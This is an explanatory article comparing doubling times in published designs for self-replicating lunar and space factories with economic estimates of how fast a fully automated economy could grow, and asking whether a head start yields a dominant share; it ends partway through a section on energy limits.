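# Self-replicating space industry: how fast it could grow and whether a head start becomes a dominant share

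## What self-replicating space industry is and why a head start might matter

Self-replicating space industry is a proposed form of manufacturing in which machines on the Moon, an asteroid or another body dig up local material, run on sunlight and build more machines like themselves. No such industry exists yet. It would grow by doubling, which can turn a short delay between two rivals into a large difference in size. If one country or company starts a year or two before the others, it might end up with most of the matter and energy in the solar system, or the others might catch up. The outcome depends largely on how fast the industries double and what eventually stops their growth.

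### Seeds, doubling and closure

A self-replicating industry, or replicator for short, is a set of machines that can together produce all or nearly all of the machines in the set. No single machine has to copy itself. For example, an excavator feeds a smelter, the smelter feeds a machine shop, and the machine shop makes parts for more of all three. The new factory also doesn't have to be identical to the old one. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), a proposal for factories that would still need some human crew, counts a factory as doubled when its mass, energy production and machine production have all doubled.

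The seed is the first equipment delivered to a site, from which the rest of the industry grows. The doubling time, T, is the time the industry takes to double its productive capacity. With a doubling time of one year, a 100-tonne seed grows to 200 tonnes after one year, 3,200 tonnes after five and 102,400 tonnes after ten. The industry builds half of that final mass in the tenth year.

A seed of mass M₀ that doubles every T years grows to M₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years. Economists usually prefer to use the continuously compounded annual growth rate, g, which equals 0.693 / T (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). An industry that doubles every year has g = 0.693, and one that doubles every two years has g = 0.347.

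The example assumes that ore and sunlight never run short, that nothing wears out, that every machine goes to work making more machines, and that the industry needs nothing from outside. The last assumption means 100% closure, where closure is the fraction of an industry's own parts, materials and energy that it can make locally. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) gives the case of 80% closure, where a fifth of the mass of each new factory has to come from Earth. These imports grow with the industry, reaching about 10,000 tonnes of parts in the tenth year of the example. For comparison, Elon Musk says SpaceX's Falcon rockets now lift about 2,500 tons a year to orbit, which he puts at 80% to 90% of everything the world launches (reported by Gerut (2026) in *‘Pure insanity’*). Raising closure to 100% would remove the imports, but the factory would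 need more kinds of manufacturing process, and so a heavier seed.

### From von Neumann to automated industry

The theory of self-reproducing machines began with the mathematician John von Neumann, who took up the problem in the 1940s after working on early electronic computers. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes objections the idea faced at the time. One was that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. Another was that self-copying leads to an infinite regress, because a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy, but that description is part of the machine and so must itself be described, and so on.

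Von Neumann's first model avoids the regress. He imagined a machine floating in a "sea" of spare parts, with a memory tape of instructions. Following the tape, the machine picks up parts, tests each one, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones into a duplicate of its own body with a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank and switches the duplicate on. The tape never has to describe itself, because the machine reads it once as instructions and then copies it.

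Von Neumann described that machine only informally. For a rigorous treatment he used a grid of squares, each of which can be in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He proved that a pattern in this grid can act as a general-purpose computer, build any pattern of a certain broad class, and build itself. Self-reproduction therefore involves no logical contradiction, but the proof doesn't show how to engineer it. The machine in the sea of parts gets its components ready-made, and Freitas and Gilbreath point out that this is where the problem of closure comes in. A factory on the Moon would have to make components from rock.

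By the late 1970s, replicating robots had appeared in popular writing and a few technical papers. The idea had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters", according to a source from the period quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought together a study group for ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara in California. A journal summary, *Advanced automation for space missions*, records that the group considered four kinds of mission that might become feasible by the end of the century. One was a self-replicating lunar factory. The team working on it proposed landing a 100-ton seed that would use only lunar resources and established processing methods, and that people on Earth could reprogram remotely. Freitas and Gilbreath edited the proceedings.

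No lunar factory had been built by the end of the twentieth century, and later designers looked for a cheaper way to start one. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) models a lunar industry in which each generation of equipment makes the next, with closure rising over time. In one version, the industry stays near 100 tonnes until it reaches full closure, and only then begins to grow exponentially. This delays growth but limits the mass that rockets must deliver.

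Economists have also studied replication, by asking what happens on Earth if machines can do all the work. People are the one input to production that factories cannot make. If robots replace them, factories can make every input they need, and growth compounds. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically, even without automating research. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from US industrial accounts that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. The method goes back to von Neumann, who also worked out how to compute the maximum growth rate of an economy that makes all its own inputs.

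Binder's factories are on Earth, where they can draw on existing mines, power stations and ports that no lunar seed would have. But automated industry could soon lead to competition over space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, lists races to seize resources beyond Earth among the challenges that very rapid AI progress would bring, and calls for early work on a legal framework for claims to them.

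### Lunar industry at the end of 2026

SpaceX has the most prominent industrial plan. In filings before its stock-market listing in June 2026, the company described factories on the Moon that would make satellites for AI computing. The factories would extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from regolith, the layer of dust and debris on the surface, and receive chips from Earth. An electromagnetic launcher called a mass driver would then throw the finished satellites off the Moon without rockets. Jaret Matthews, a former SpaceX engineer, told Gerut that launching from the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to launch from Earth.

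*Musk's Moon mania*, in The Space Review, quotes Musk describing a "self-growing city on the Moon", which may not mean replication. A replicator has to keep enough of its product to enlarge itself, whereas a satellite factory sends its product away. On a call with investors in August 2026, Musk said that robots would scale up lunar manufacturing and that this would make the mass driver possible (Wall 2026, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*). That is growth on site, at least in part, but Musk did not say that the factories would make the robots.

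A lunar factory would face considerable practical obstacles. Most places on the Moon have about 14 days of sunlight followed by 14 of darkness, so a solar-powered factory would have to store a lot of energy, use another power source or shut down during the dark period. Lunar dust is abrasive and clings to solar panels. SpaceX told investors that its lunar plans rely on unproven technology and may not be commercially feasible, according to Devdiscourse's *SpaceX's Ambitious Pursuit*. But in Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, said that a lunar satellite factory would probably make economic sense, though building the infrastructure would be very expensive.

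NASA is buying transport and basic services. On November 7, 2026 it chose eight companies, including SpaceX, Blue Origin and Lockheed Martin, to compete for contracts to carry equipment to the Moon. The contracts could be worth up to $10 billion over the next decade. NASA separately awarded a combined $1.3 billion to Blue Origin, Impulse Space and Arrow Science and Technology for tasks such as moving cargo and surveying the surface with drones. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes these awards as part of NASA's plan for a permanent outpost, the Moon Base. The plan starts with robotic exploration near the south pole, then adds power, cargo and communications systems between 2029 and 2032, and living quarters for longer stays after that. None of these awards pays for a factory, though a factory would need the same power and transport.

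Nobody has a full replicator on Earth either. Perhaps the closest familiar example is RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that can print many of its own plastic parts, but someone must still buy the motors and electronics and assemble it. Binder writes that the factories and machines that full automation would require "do not yet exist". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* may make progress easier to measure. It tracks, industry by industry, how far production has moved toward loops that replicate without human labour.

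### The energy and matter at stake

Against these modest beginnings stands a very large prize. The table gives standard approximate values.

| Quantity | Size | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's energy use | 2 × 10¹³ watts | |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | nearly 9,000 times human use |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | about 2 billion times what Earth intercepts |
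| Mass of the asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | about 3% of the Moon |
| Mass of the Moon | 7.3 × 10²² kg | about 1.2% of Earth |
| Mass of Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | about 4.5 Moons |

Almost all of the Sun's light misses the planets and leaves the solar system. To catch a large part of it, an industry would have to build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Mercury is a natural source of material because it is massive and close to the Sun.

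Repeated doubling makes even these quantities look reachable. Humanity's present energy use is about 44 doublings short of the Sun's whole output. A 100-tonne seed would need about 54 doublings to match the mass of the asteroid belt, and only seven more to match Mercury. Reaching Mercury's mass would take about a human lifetime at one doubling a year, or about six centuries at one every ten years. These masses are upper limits, since no industry could turn a whole planet into useful machines, but losing even nine-tenths of the material would make the final industry only a little more than three doublings smaller.

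Space factories would have to keep increasing their annual production to capture even 1% of the Sun's output in a practical amount of time. Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon* quotes Musk as writing that a lunar mass driver could launch AI satellites with 500 to 1,000 terawatts of power each year and harness "a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power". A thousand terawatts is about fifty times what humanity uses now. Factories that added that much every year would take about 3.8 billion years to reach 1% of the Sun's output if their production stayed constant, but only about 32 years if it doubled annually.

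### What a share is a share of

Having "most of the solar system" can mean several things, and people arguing about head starts tend to switch between them. A party may have most of the installed industry, meaning the machines that exist at a given time. It may produce most of the output. Or it may control most of the matter and energy and be able to keep others from using them, whether or not it has built anything there.

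A party's shares of installed industry, power and resources can differ widely. Suppose a leader owns 80% of all solar collectors in space and keeps them at Earth's distance from the Sun, while a latecomer has the other 20% near Mercury, where sunlight is on average almost seven times as strong. If the collectors are equally good, the latecomer gets more than 60% of the power. The gap between industry and resources can be even wider. The 100,000-tonne industry of the earlier example might be 100% of the industry in space, yet its mass would equal only about one part in 23 trillion of the asteroid belt. Conversely, a party with a single small machine on a large asteroid could control the whole asteroid if everyone else respected the claim or could not challenge it.

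The question about head starts is whether a lead can become a majority, and whether that majority can then become permanent. Binder gives the simplest reason to think a lead can become a majority: when an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. With only two parties, the leader would have four-fifths of the total. Whether the majority becomes permanent depends on what happens up to and beyond saturation, the point at which usable matter, sunlight or sites are taken and growth stops. A leader with four-fifths of all the factories in its tenth year would have left nearly every asteroid untouched, and a latecomer could still reach them.

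## Doubling times in published designs for space factories

In Binder's example, a two-year lead gives a factor of four because the economy doubles once a year. Published designs for space factories imply doubling times from about four months to two years. The same lead would give a factor of about 80 with the fastest doubling time and two with the slowest.

Few of these figures were calculated and none was measured. In several cases the designers simply chose a time. The designs also use different terms, such as "replication time", "generation" or "cycle", for periods that can be much longer or shorter than the time an industry takes to double. The comparison below therefore converts each figure into a doubling time in calendar years.

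### The 1980 lunar factory

The seed of the NASA factory weighs 100 tonnes, a figure the summer-study team kept from a NASA working group the year before. In 1979 that group considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon after landing 100 tonnes of equipment. According to Freitas and Merkle, it estimated that this would take 6,000 years with machinery that could not replicate and less than 20 with machinery that could. One hundred tonnes was very roughly what four Apollo missions could land, and some of the equipment could not be made much smaller. For example, an acid-leaching plant for extracting elements from soil has a practical minimum mass of about a tonne, and the seed includes two of 1.25 tonnes each.

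After landing, the seed unfolds into a disc 120 metres across under a canopy of solar cells. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc, and chemical plants separate it into useful materials. Other machines cast and laser-cut parts from basalt, iron, aluminium and magnesium, and assembly robots add new machinery at the rim. The team thought the factory could in principle make all its own parts. But the earlier studies of non-replicating space manufacturing that Freitas and Gilbreath cite reached only 90% to 96% closure. Microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments would still come from Earth.

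The one-year replication time is a "strawman", the study's word for a provisional figure to argue about. The team worked backwards from it, listing the machines needed to make 100 tonnes of factory components in a year. They estimated that these machines would weigh between 63 and 146 tonnes in total and draw between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts. The nominal design uses 1.7 megawatts. Since 100 tonnes falls within the estimated mass range, the team concluded that the seed was tentatively feasible. The estimates also fit other replication times, since machines weighing 63 tonnes would make their own weight in less than eight months, and machines weighing 146 tonnes would take about a year and a half.

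The study's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the lunar night. Doubling takes one working year, or two calendar years. Paving the site and unpacking take up the first working year, so a second factory would be ready four years after landing.

In that schedule, each factory builds its own copy. If all the factories instead work together on one copy at a time, each new one starts contributing sooner. In the study's formula, the Nth factory then takes 1/N of a working year to build, and the industry soon grows by a factor of about 2.72 every working year instead of 2. The doubling time drops to about 1.4 calendar years. After 18 working years, the cooperating factories make 3.7 billion tonnes a year, compared with 13 million for factories that work separately.

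Crowding could slow both versions. Two participants in the study, Taneja and Walsh, argued that identical units packed on flat ground can double only for as many generations as each unit has sides. After that, the units in the middle have no free edge to build on, and growth becomes quadratic. The team replied that channels for materials and communication could connect the inner units to the outside. NASA never funded the plan, so nobody has tested any of this with hardware.

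### Self-reproducing machines for the desert

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a replicator for use on Earth. Freitas and Merkle describe it as a large array of solar cells and a colony of specialised machines called auxons. Its inputs are sunlight, dirt and air.

According to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, digging auxons scrape an inch of soil off the desert floor, and transport auxons carry it to electric ovens that extract iron, aluminium and silicon. Production auxons shape these into machine parts and solar panels, which assembly auxons fit into place. The colony doubles every six months in Discover's account, while Freitas and Merkle give a replication time of about 1.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or four and a half months. Either would make the auxons several times faster than the lunar factory, although they have advantages that a lunar machine would lack,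 including a free supply of air.

Freitas and Merkle also suggest a rule that replication time rises with the fourth root of mass, so a replicator 16 times as heavy would take twice as long to copy itself. Their own examples fit this rule badly. They list the auxons at about 20 kilograms, which seems right for one suitcase-sized robot but leaves out the ovens and solar panels it depends on. A self-copying space probe that Freitas designed before the NASA study weighs 443 tonnes, 4.4 times as much as the lunar factory. The rule predicts that the probe would take about one and a half times as long as the factory to replicate, but its listed replication time is 53.7 years.

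### A lunar industry in seven generations

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a lunar industry that starts with machines that cannot replicate and raises closure from one generation of equipment to the next. The model, which first appeared in 2013, is a spreadsheet that balances mass, energy and production time.

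The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes. It consists of five excavators, two chemical plants, a metals refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, a power station and three humanoid robots that people operate from Earth. It draws 64 kilowatts and turns 20 kilograms of regolith an hour into 4 kilograms of parts. The table shows how the industry grows from there.

| Generation | Weight of a machine (imported version = 1) | What the Moon can newly make | Electronics |
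|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | Water, gases, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Arrive inside finished machines |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | Nothing new, but more of it | Boxes from Earth |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | Plastics, rubbers, some chemicals | Crude components made locally, boxes from Earth |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | More chemicals, simple fabrics | 90% local, chips from Earth |
| 4.0 | 1 | Layered and other advanced materials | 95% local, first chip-making machines under construction |
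| 5.0 | 1 | The same materials on a large scale | 99% local, including chips |
| 6.0 | 1 | All necessary materials | 100% local |

The second generation's alloys are poor, so its machines have to be two and a half times as heavy as the first generation's. Generation 2.5 is no more sophisticated and works alongside the second, adding plastics and other materials. Lunar machines don't become as light as the ones that came from Earth until the fourth generation.

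A rough calculation from the model's numbers shows why growth then speeds up. The imported set's eight printers, each printing half a kilogram an hour and powered 70% of the time, produce about 49 tonnes of parts in two years. That is enough for two and a half second-generation sets, which weigh about 19 tonnes each (7.7 × 2.5). Once a set weighs 7.7 tonnes again, the same 49 tonnes would be enough for more than six.

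Metzger and colleagues' model has a lower figure, at most two new sets per year from each existing set, because part of the output goes into other things. The third generation makes 80 tonnes of construction equipment, which the fourth uses to put up dust-free buildings for chip-making. The fifth reserves 120 tonnes for six spacecraft that will carry a seed to the asteroid belt. The industry also needs many more robots.

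Closure rises more slowly than these numbers suggest. Electronics are only about 5% of the first set's mass, but lunar industry cannot make all of them until the sixth generation.

With the printers at full speed, the industry reaches 40,000 tonnes and as many as 100,000 robots, with a total of 41 tonnes landed. If the generations are two years apart, the industry doubles a little over 12 times in 12 years, or about once a year. In the version that delays growth to save on launches, the factories run at half speed. Only 12 tonnes have to land, over about 20 years, but the final industry weighs 156 tonnes. Halving the rate of production makes the final industry about 250 times smaller because the shortfall compounds through every generation.

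The model is also sensitive to sunlight. The assumed 70% working time requires a site on one of the high points near the lunar poles where the Sun rarely sets. Nearer the equator the industry could work about 40% of the time, and in the model it ends up less than a tenth of the size. Printer speed may be the weakest point. Commercial machines at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that rate each generation of equipment might need ten years to produce the next. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in metal, which they expect would reach one kilogram an hour. If robots took three times as long to assemble things, the landed mass would rise to about 83 tonnes or the schedule would stretch by another six to eight years.

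Metzger and colleagues assume that the industry triples every year once it can make everything, a doubling time of about seven and a half months. This matches the upper limit of two new sets per set per year, if the old sets keep running. At that rate, its energy use would pass that of the United States in 11 years and reach a million times the US level 12 years later. They also use the model to warn about national security: the first nation to control such an industry would have "a perpetual lead in industrial power" over the second, at least until the solar system's limits began to slow growth. This assumes the second nation never finds a way to grow faster than the first.

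### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) covers a much later stage of industry. It examines whether a civilisation could collect enough energy to send probes to other galaxies, and part of its answer is a plan to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar collectors on the planet. These power mining, which supplies material for more collectors, and the new collectors power more mining.

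The pace depends on several assumptions. The collectors convert a third of the sunlight that falls on them into usable energy, and a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material off Mercury. Half of the planet's mass becomes collectors, and each batch of material takes five years to process and put into orbit. Under these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four.

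The five-year cycle implies a doubling time of between six and seven months, because each cycle multiplies the swarm's collector area several hundred times. One square kilometre of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun delivers about 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that power, used for five years, can lift roughly five million tonnes out of Mercury's gravity, and half of this material becomes collectors. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to about 4 kilograms per square metre. At that thickness, the first batch makes more than 600 square kilometres of collectors.

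Energy hardly limits this industry. On the same figures, a collector in orbit would take about three days to collect as much energy as was used to mine, make and launch it. The doubling time depends almost entirely on the assumed five-year delay, and would fall below two months if the delay were one year. The model includes the mines, refineries and launchers only as a share of the energy budget, so it cannot show how long they would take to build. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a critique of the plan, treats it as "exploratory engineering", the study of what might be physically possible even if no existing technology can do it.

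### A guided factory and a printed replicator

Mikhail Shubov's *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* estimates the number of doublings but does not fix how long each one takes. Shubov hopes for less than a year, which would produce a large colony within two decades, and expects about ten years of slower growth first while crews set up the equipment. Growth from the first factory to a Dyson swarm would take about 50 doublings. The stages Shubov describes add up to between 55 and 63, but the masses support the figure of about 50. For example, the last stage runs from a trillion tonnes to 10¹⁹ tonnes, which is about 23 doublings, not the 30 to 33 Shubov allows.

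Shubov gives no seed mass. Since the colony weighs several million tonnes after 10 to 12 doublings, it must start at roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tonnes, far more than the other lunar designs. Its power comes from solar panels on the Moon, heat engines running on concentrated sunlight on Mercury, nuclear reactors on Mars, and either reactors or solar heat in the asteroid belt. The factory makes metals, plastics, propellant and simple machines, and receives its most complicated machinery from Earth. Except on the Moon, where people could run it remotely, its crew has to grow almost as fast as the factory.

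Shubov calculates one part of the doubling time. A 25-tonne machine for making steel pipe can produce its own mass in pipe in two days. A typical piece of metal has to pass through about five machines and assembly robots, and Shubov estimates that such a chain would produce its own mass in 12 to 20 days. The estimate leaves out mining, smelting and power generation, so a whole factory would take longer to do the same.

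In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, Ellery (2017) estimates that there would be on the order of a million replicators six years after the first starts work on the Moon, assuming six months per generation. In Ellery's example, each machine makes two copies per generation, so the population triples every six months and reaches about 530,000 after 12 generations. Doubling every six months would give only about 4,000. Tripling every six months is equivalent to a doubling time of 3.8 months, the shortest of any of these designs.

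The six months are an assumption that Ellery's practical work had not got far enough to test. By 2017 Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, had built electric motors with some 3D-printed parts but had not yet printed electronics. The design avoids chip factories by using vacuum tubes, which need only metal alloys, tungsten and glass. Iron and steel replace aluminium and titanium in structures, and silicone replaces most other plastics. Vacuum-tube devices would also turn solar heat into electricity, and flywheels would store it. Ellery expected a working prototype within six years and a version ready for flight two or three years after that.

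Ellery's main argument is that a replicator's growth would outweigh the discount investors apply to future income. At 10% a year, a dollar due in six years is worth 56 cents today, which counts against space projects because they take a long time to earn money. An ordinary factory has a fixed capacity and so a fixed income, but a replicator's capacity would grow about half a millionfold in those six years. Income would grow that much only if the last machine sold its output at the same price as the first, and that many factories selling similar goods would almost certainly drive the price down. Ellery admits that it would be hard to attract investors, but gives a different reason, which is that the economics are so unfamiliar.

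### Comparing the estimates

Elon Musk made the most prominent recent forecast in September 2026, when he predicted on X that industry on the Moon and Mars would grow very rapidly until it reached natural limits. In *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles*, Rochefort (2026) compares the prediction with a space industry that doubles every year, and describes Musk's vision as much bigger and much faster. Musk is an interested party, since rapid growth on the Moon would increase demand for SpaceX's rockets. His forecast belongs in the table as a statement of what he expects or hopes for, and is weaker evidence than a design whose masses and power needs others can check.

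| Estimate | Seed | Power | Made locally | Doubling time | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Gilbreath | 100 t | Solar, 1.7 MW | At least 90%, with 100% as the aim | 2 years, or 1.4 if factories cooperate | Assumed, then checked against mass and power |
| Lackner and Wendt | About 20 kg per robot, plus ovens and panels | Solar | Machines and solar panels, from dirt and air | 4.5 to 6 months | Estimated for an untested design |
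| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 t at first, 12 to 41 t landed in total | Solar, 64 kW at first | Rises to 100% | About 1 year, then 7.5 months | Calculated from assumed printer speed and sunlight |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 1 km² of collectors | Solar, about 3 GW | Everything | 6 to 7 months | Follows from an assumed five-year cycle |
| Shubov | Perhaps 1,000 to 4,000 t | Solar or nuclear | Most things, except complex machinery | Under 1 year | Hoped for |
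| Ellery | Not specified | Solar heat | Almost everything, with vacuum tubes for chips | 3.8 months | Assumed |
| Musk | None | None | None | 1 year or less | Forecast |

Much of the spread in doubling times comes from differences in what each industry has to copy. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated how much lunar soil a factory must process to obtain every element in its own machines. Their design contains 18 elements and needs 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine. A factory using the 84 elements that American industry uses would need almost 3,000 kilograms. Ellery's design keeps its list of materials short by using vacuum tubes, which are bulkier and slower than chips. Armstrong and Sandberg count little except solar collectors, which are about the simplest product a space factory could make.

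The designs also differ in power. The NASA seed has 17 watts per kilogram of machinery and Metzger's first set has about 8, while Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors supply more than 700 watts per kilogram. Making a kilogram of new machinery takes about 540 megajoules in the nominal NASA design, but only 58 megajoules of electricity in Metzger's first set, which also uses heat from solar concentrators. Metzger's figure looks optimistic, since Shubov gives 80 megajoules just for extracting a kilogram of aluminium by simple electrolysis. However, Metzger's model has some margin because it builds far more solar cells than it needs.

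Imports make the early doublings easier. Metzger's first machines use electronics from Earth, and Shubov's factory does not make most complicated machinery, so neither needs the equipment to make its hardest products. The NASA factory and Ellery's replicator are meant to need few or no imports, yet Ellery's has the shortest doubling time on the list and NASA's has the longest. The designers' choices explain this gap better than any difference in engineering, since Freitas and Gilbreath chose a working year for the NASA factory and Ellery chose six months. Metzger and colleagues come closest to calculating a doubling time, but they had to assume printers three to five times as fast as the commercial machines of the time.

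## Doubling times calculated from present industry, and physical limits on speed

A doubling time can be calculated from data on existing industry instead of simply chosen. Factories on Earth already make nearly everything that goes into a factory, and governments record what each industry uses. Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy would double about once a year is based on these records. The technical series behind the estimate, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), sets out the calculation.

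### How fast an economy can copy itself

The calculation starts with input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining. Binder uses US tables for 2017 that cover 398 industries, and adds data on the machines and buildings each industry needs and how quickly these wear out.

A toy economy with two industries, one making equipment and the other making electricity, shows how the method works. Each machine in the equipment industry needs the output of one solar array to run. A running machine does 1.6 units of work a year, and building either a machine or an array takes one unit. An economy with 100 machines and 100 arrays does 160 units of work a year, so it can add 80 of each. The economy grows at a rate of 0.8 per year and doubles in about ten months (0.693 / 0.8 = 0.87 years).

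No other split grows faster for long, because each new machine needs an array to power it and a surplus of either sits idle. An industry that takes a lot of work to expand also slows all the others. Suppose an array takes three units of work instead of one. A new machine and its array then take four units, so the growth rate falls to 1.6 / 4 = 0.4 and the doubling time rises to about 21 months, even though the machines are as good as before.

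For 398 industries, the calculation becomes an equation for a list of outputs, x:

x = (A + D + gK) x

A gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and K the equipment and buildings it needs. Under this equation, everything the economy makes goes into supplies, replacement or expansion. Only one value of g satisfies the equation with every industry producing a positive amount. This value, called the Von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest rate at which the whole economy could keep growing. At that rate, construction and machinery would make up about 37% of output, compared with 6% in the United States today.

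### Results for a fully automated economy

Binder replaces human workers with $30,000 robots and data-centre computing, then adds other costs one at a time. The table gives results for two ways of running the factories. Under wartime-style utilisation, they work day and night but stop for maintenance and tool changes. Non-stop operation, without even those stops, is a theoretical maximum.

| Assumptions | Wartime-style: growth rate per year | Doubling time | Non-stop: growth rate per year | Doubling time |
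|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels also need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| New equipment also takes a month to start work, and buildings six months | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |

All these rates assume that the economy reinvests everything it makes and that technology stays as it was in 2017. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the rate of 0.79 would fall to 0.46, a doubling time of 18 months. The result doesn't depend much on using American data. With free labour and factories running as they do now, most of the 18 rich countries that Binder checked have rates between 0.39 (Germany) and 0.68 (France). Britain and Ireland have higher rates, but Binder considers their data unreliable.

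The source of power makes a bigger difference. The economy in the table still burns fossil fuels. If solar panels and batteries supplied all its energy at the costs projected for 2030, the 0.79 would fall to 0.45. With nuclear power, it would fall to 0.50. The doubling times would then be about 18 months with solar and 17 with nuclear, not counting construction delays. A space factory has no coal or oil, so these figures are a better starting point for it than the headline figure of one year.

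The rates also describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double the first time and about two years the second. The size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little. In a simplified version of the model, the economy takes about five years to double if it puts 13% of its income into self-copying industry, and about twelve if it puts in 0.1%. Designers could avoid the slow first doubling by giving a space seed the right mix from the start.

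### Faster methods and experience

Methods from 2017 suit an economy in which workers are expensive and borrowing is cheap. In the third part of the series, Binder adapts them to cheap robot labour. Factories no longer need offices or payroll departments. Machines can be cheaper and wear out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a negligible part of the total for most of its life. Some old methods become attractive again. In Binder's example, a steel mill from 1947 employs ten times as many people as a modern one but needs far less machinery per tonne of steel. Together, these changes give a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

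That range still depends on fossil fuels. If only the offices and other human facilities are removed, and there are no construction delays, the maximum growth rate is 1.15 per year. With power from present-day solar panels, it falls to 0.48 per year, which brings the doubling time back to about 17 months.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) uses simpler methods to estimate a doubling time of about a year. US manufacturers add value each year equal to about half of their physical capital, so they would need about two years to replace it all. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make this two to four times faster. They also consider a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night, which would do about $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots raises this to between one and two years,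 and savings on human planning and office work bring it back to about one. The agreement with Binder's estimate is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent, since Binder was one of the people who suggested the manufacturing method to Davidson and Hadshar.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shorten as producers gain experience. In related industries, costs typically halve after production has doubled between one and five times, and a robot that costs half as much can be copied twice as fast. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, roughly a billion times the number built by 2025. If costs kept following this trend until production reached that scale, the doubling time would fall to a few days, even on their cautious assumptions. But they warn that any machine whose costs fell more slowly could delay the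 rest if it had no substitute.

### Scarce materials and slow tasks

Scarce materials might slow growth less than one would expect. If the economy grew tenfold, copper miners would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% today, and would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal. But metal mining is such a small part of the economy that Binder expects poorer ores to lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year over the first few doublings. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a harder limit, because Binder estimates that there is only enough left to build about one more copy of the world's physical capital.

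Economists often worry more about slow tasks than about scarce materials. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that such "weak links" limit explosive growth. If a factory needs both welding and inspection, faster welding stops raising output once the inspectors cannot keep up. Binder replies that people freed from other tasks could move to the ones that remain. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

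Twentyfold growth would transform an economy on Earth, but it is only a little more than four doublings, and going from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's whole output would take about 44. Even if machines could do all but one task in a thousand, the supply of workers would run out after about ten doublings. Binder's reply is therefore much stronger for the first few years of growth on Earth than for an industry that has to fill the solar system. A factory in space also has no large workforce nearby to do the remaining tasks.

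Computer chips could be a bottleneck because their supply chains are so long. Binder, replying to readers as djbinder, argues that chip factories are too small a part of the total to slow growth much, and that an economy could make up for their long lead times by expanding chip production. This assumes that AI needs about as much computing as a human brain. Binder accepts that growth could slow considerably if AI needed a thousand times as much, but expects the problem to be short-lived.

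Actual growth may also be slower than the maximum rate. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. Binder comes close to agreeing, since the series describes predictions of slow growth as predictions that full automation will not happen and acknowledges that they may be right.

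### Physical limits on speed

Energy limits how short the doubling time can be, however good the technology. A solar array's energy payback time is the time it takes to produce as much energy as went into making it. Even if all the arrays' energy went into building more arrays, their growth rate could not exceed 1 divided by the payback time. For example, an array that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days, so the number of arrays could grow no faster than 0.1 per day and would take at least 6.9 days to double.

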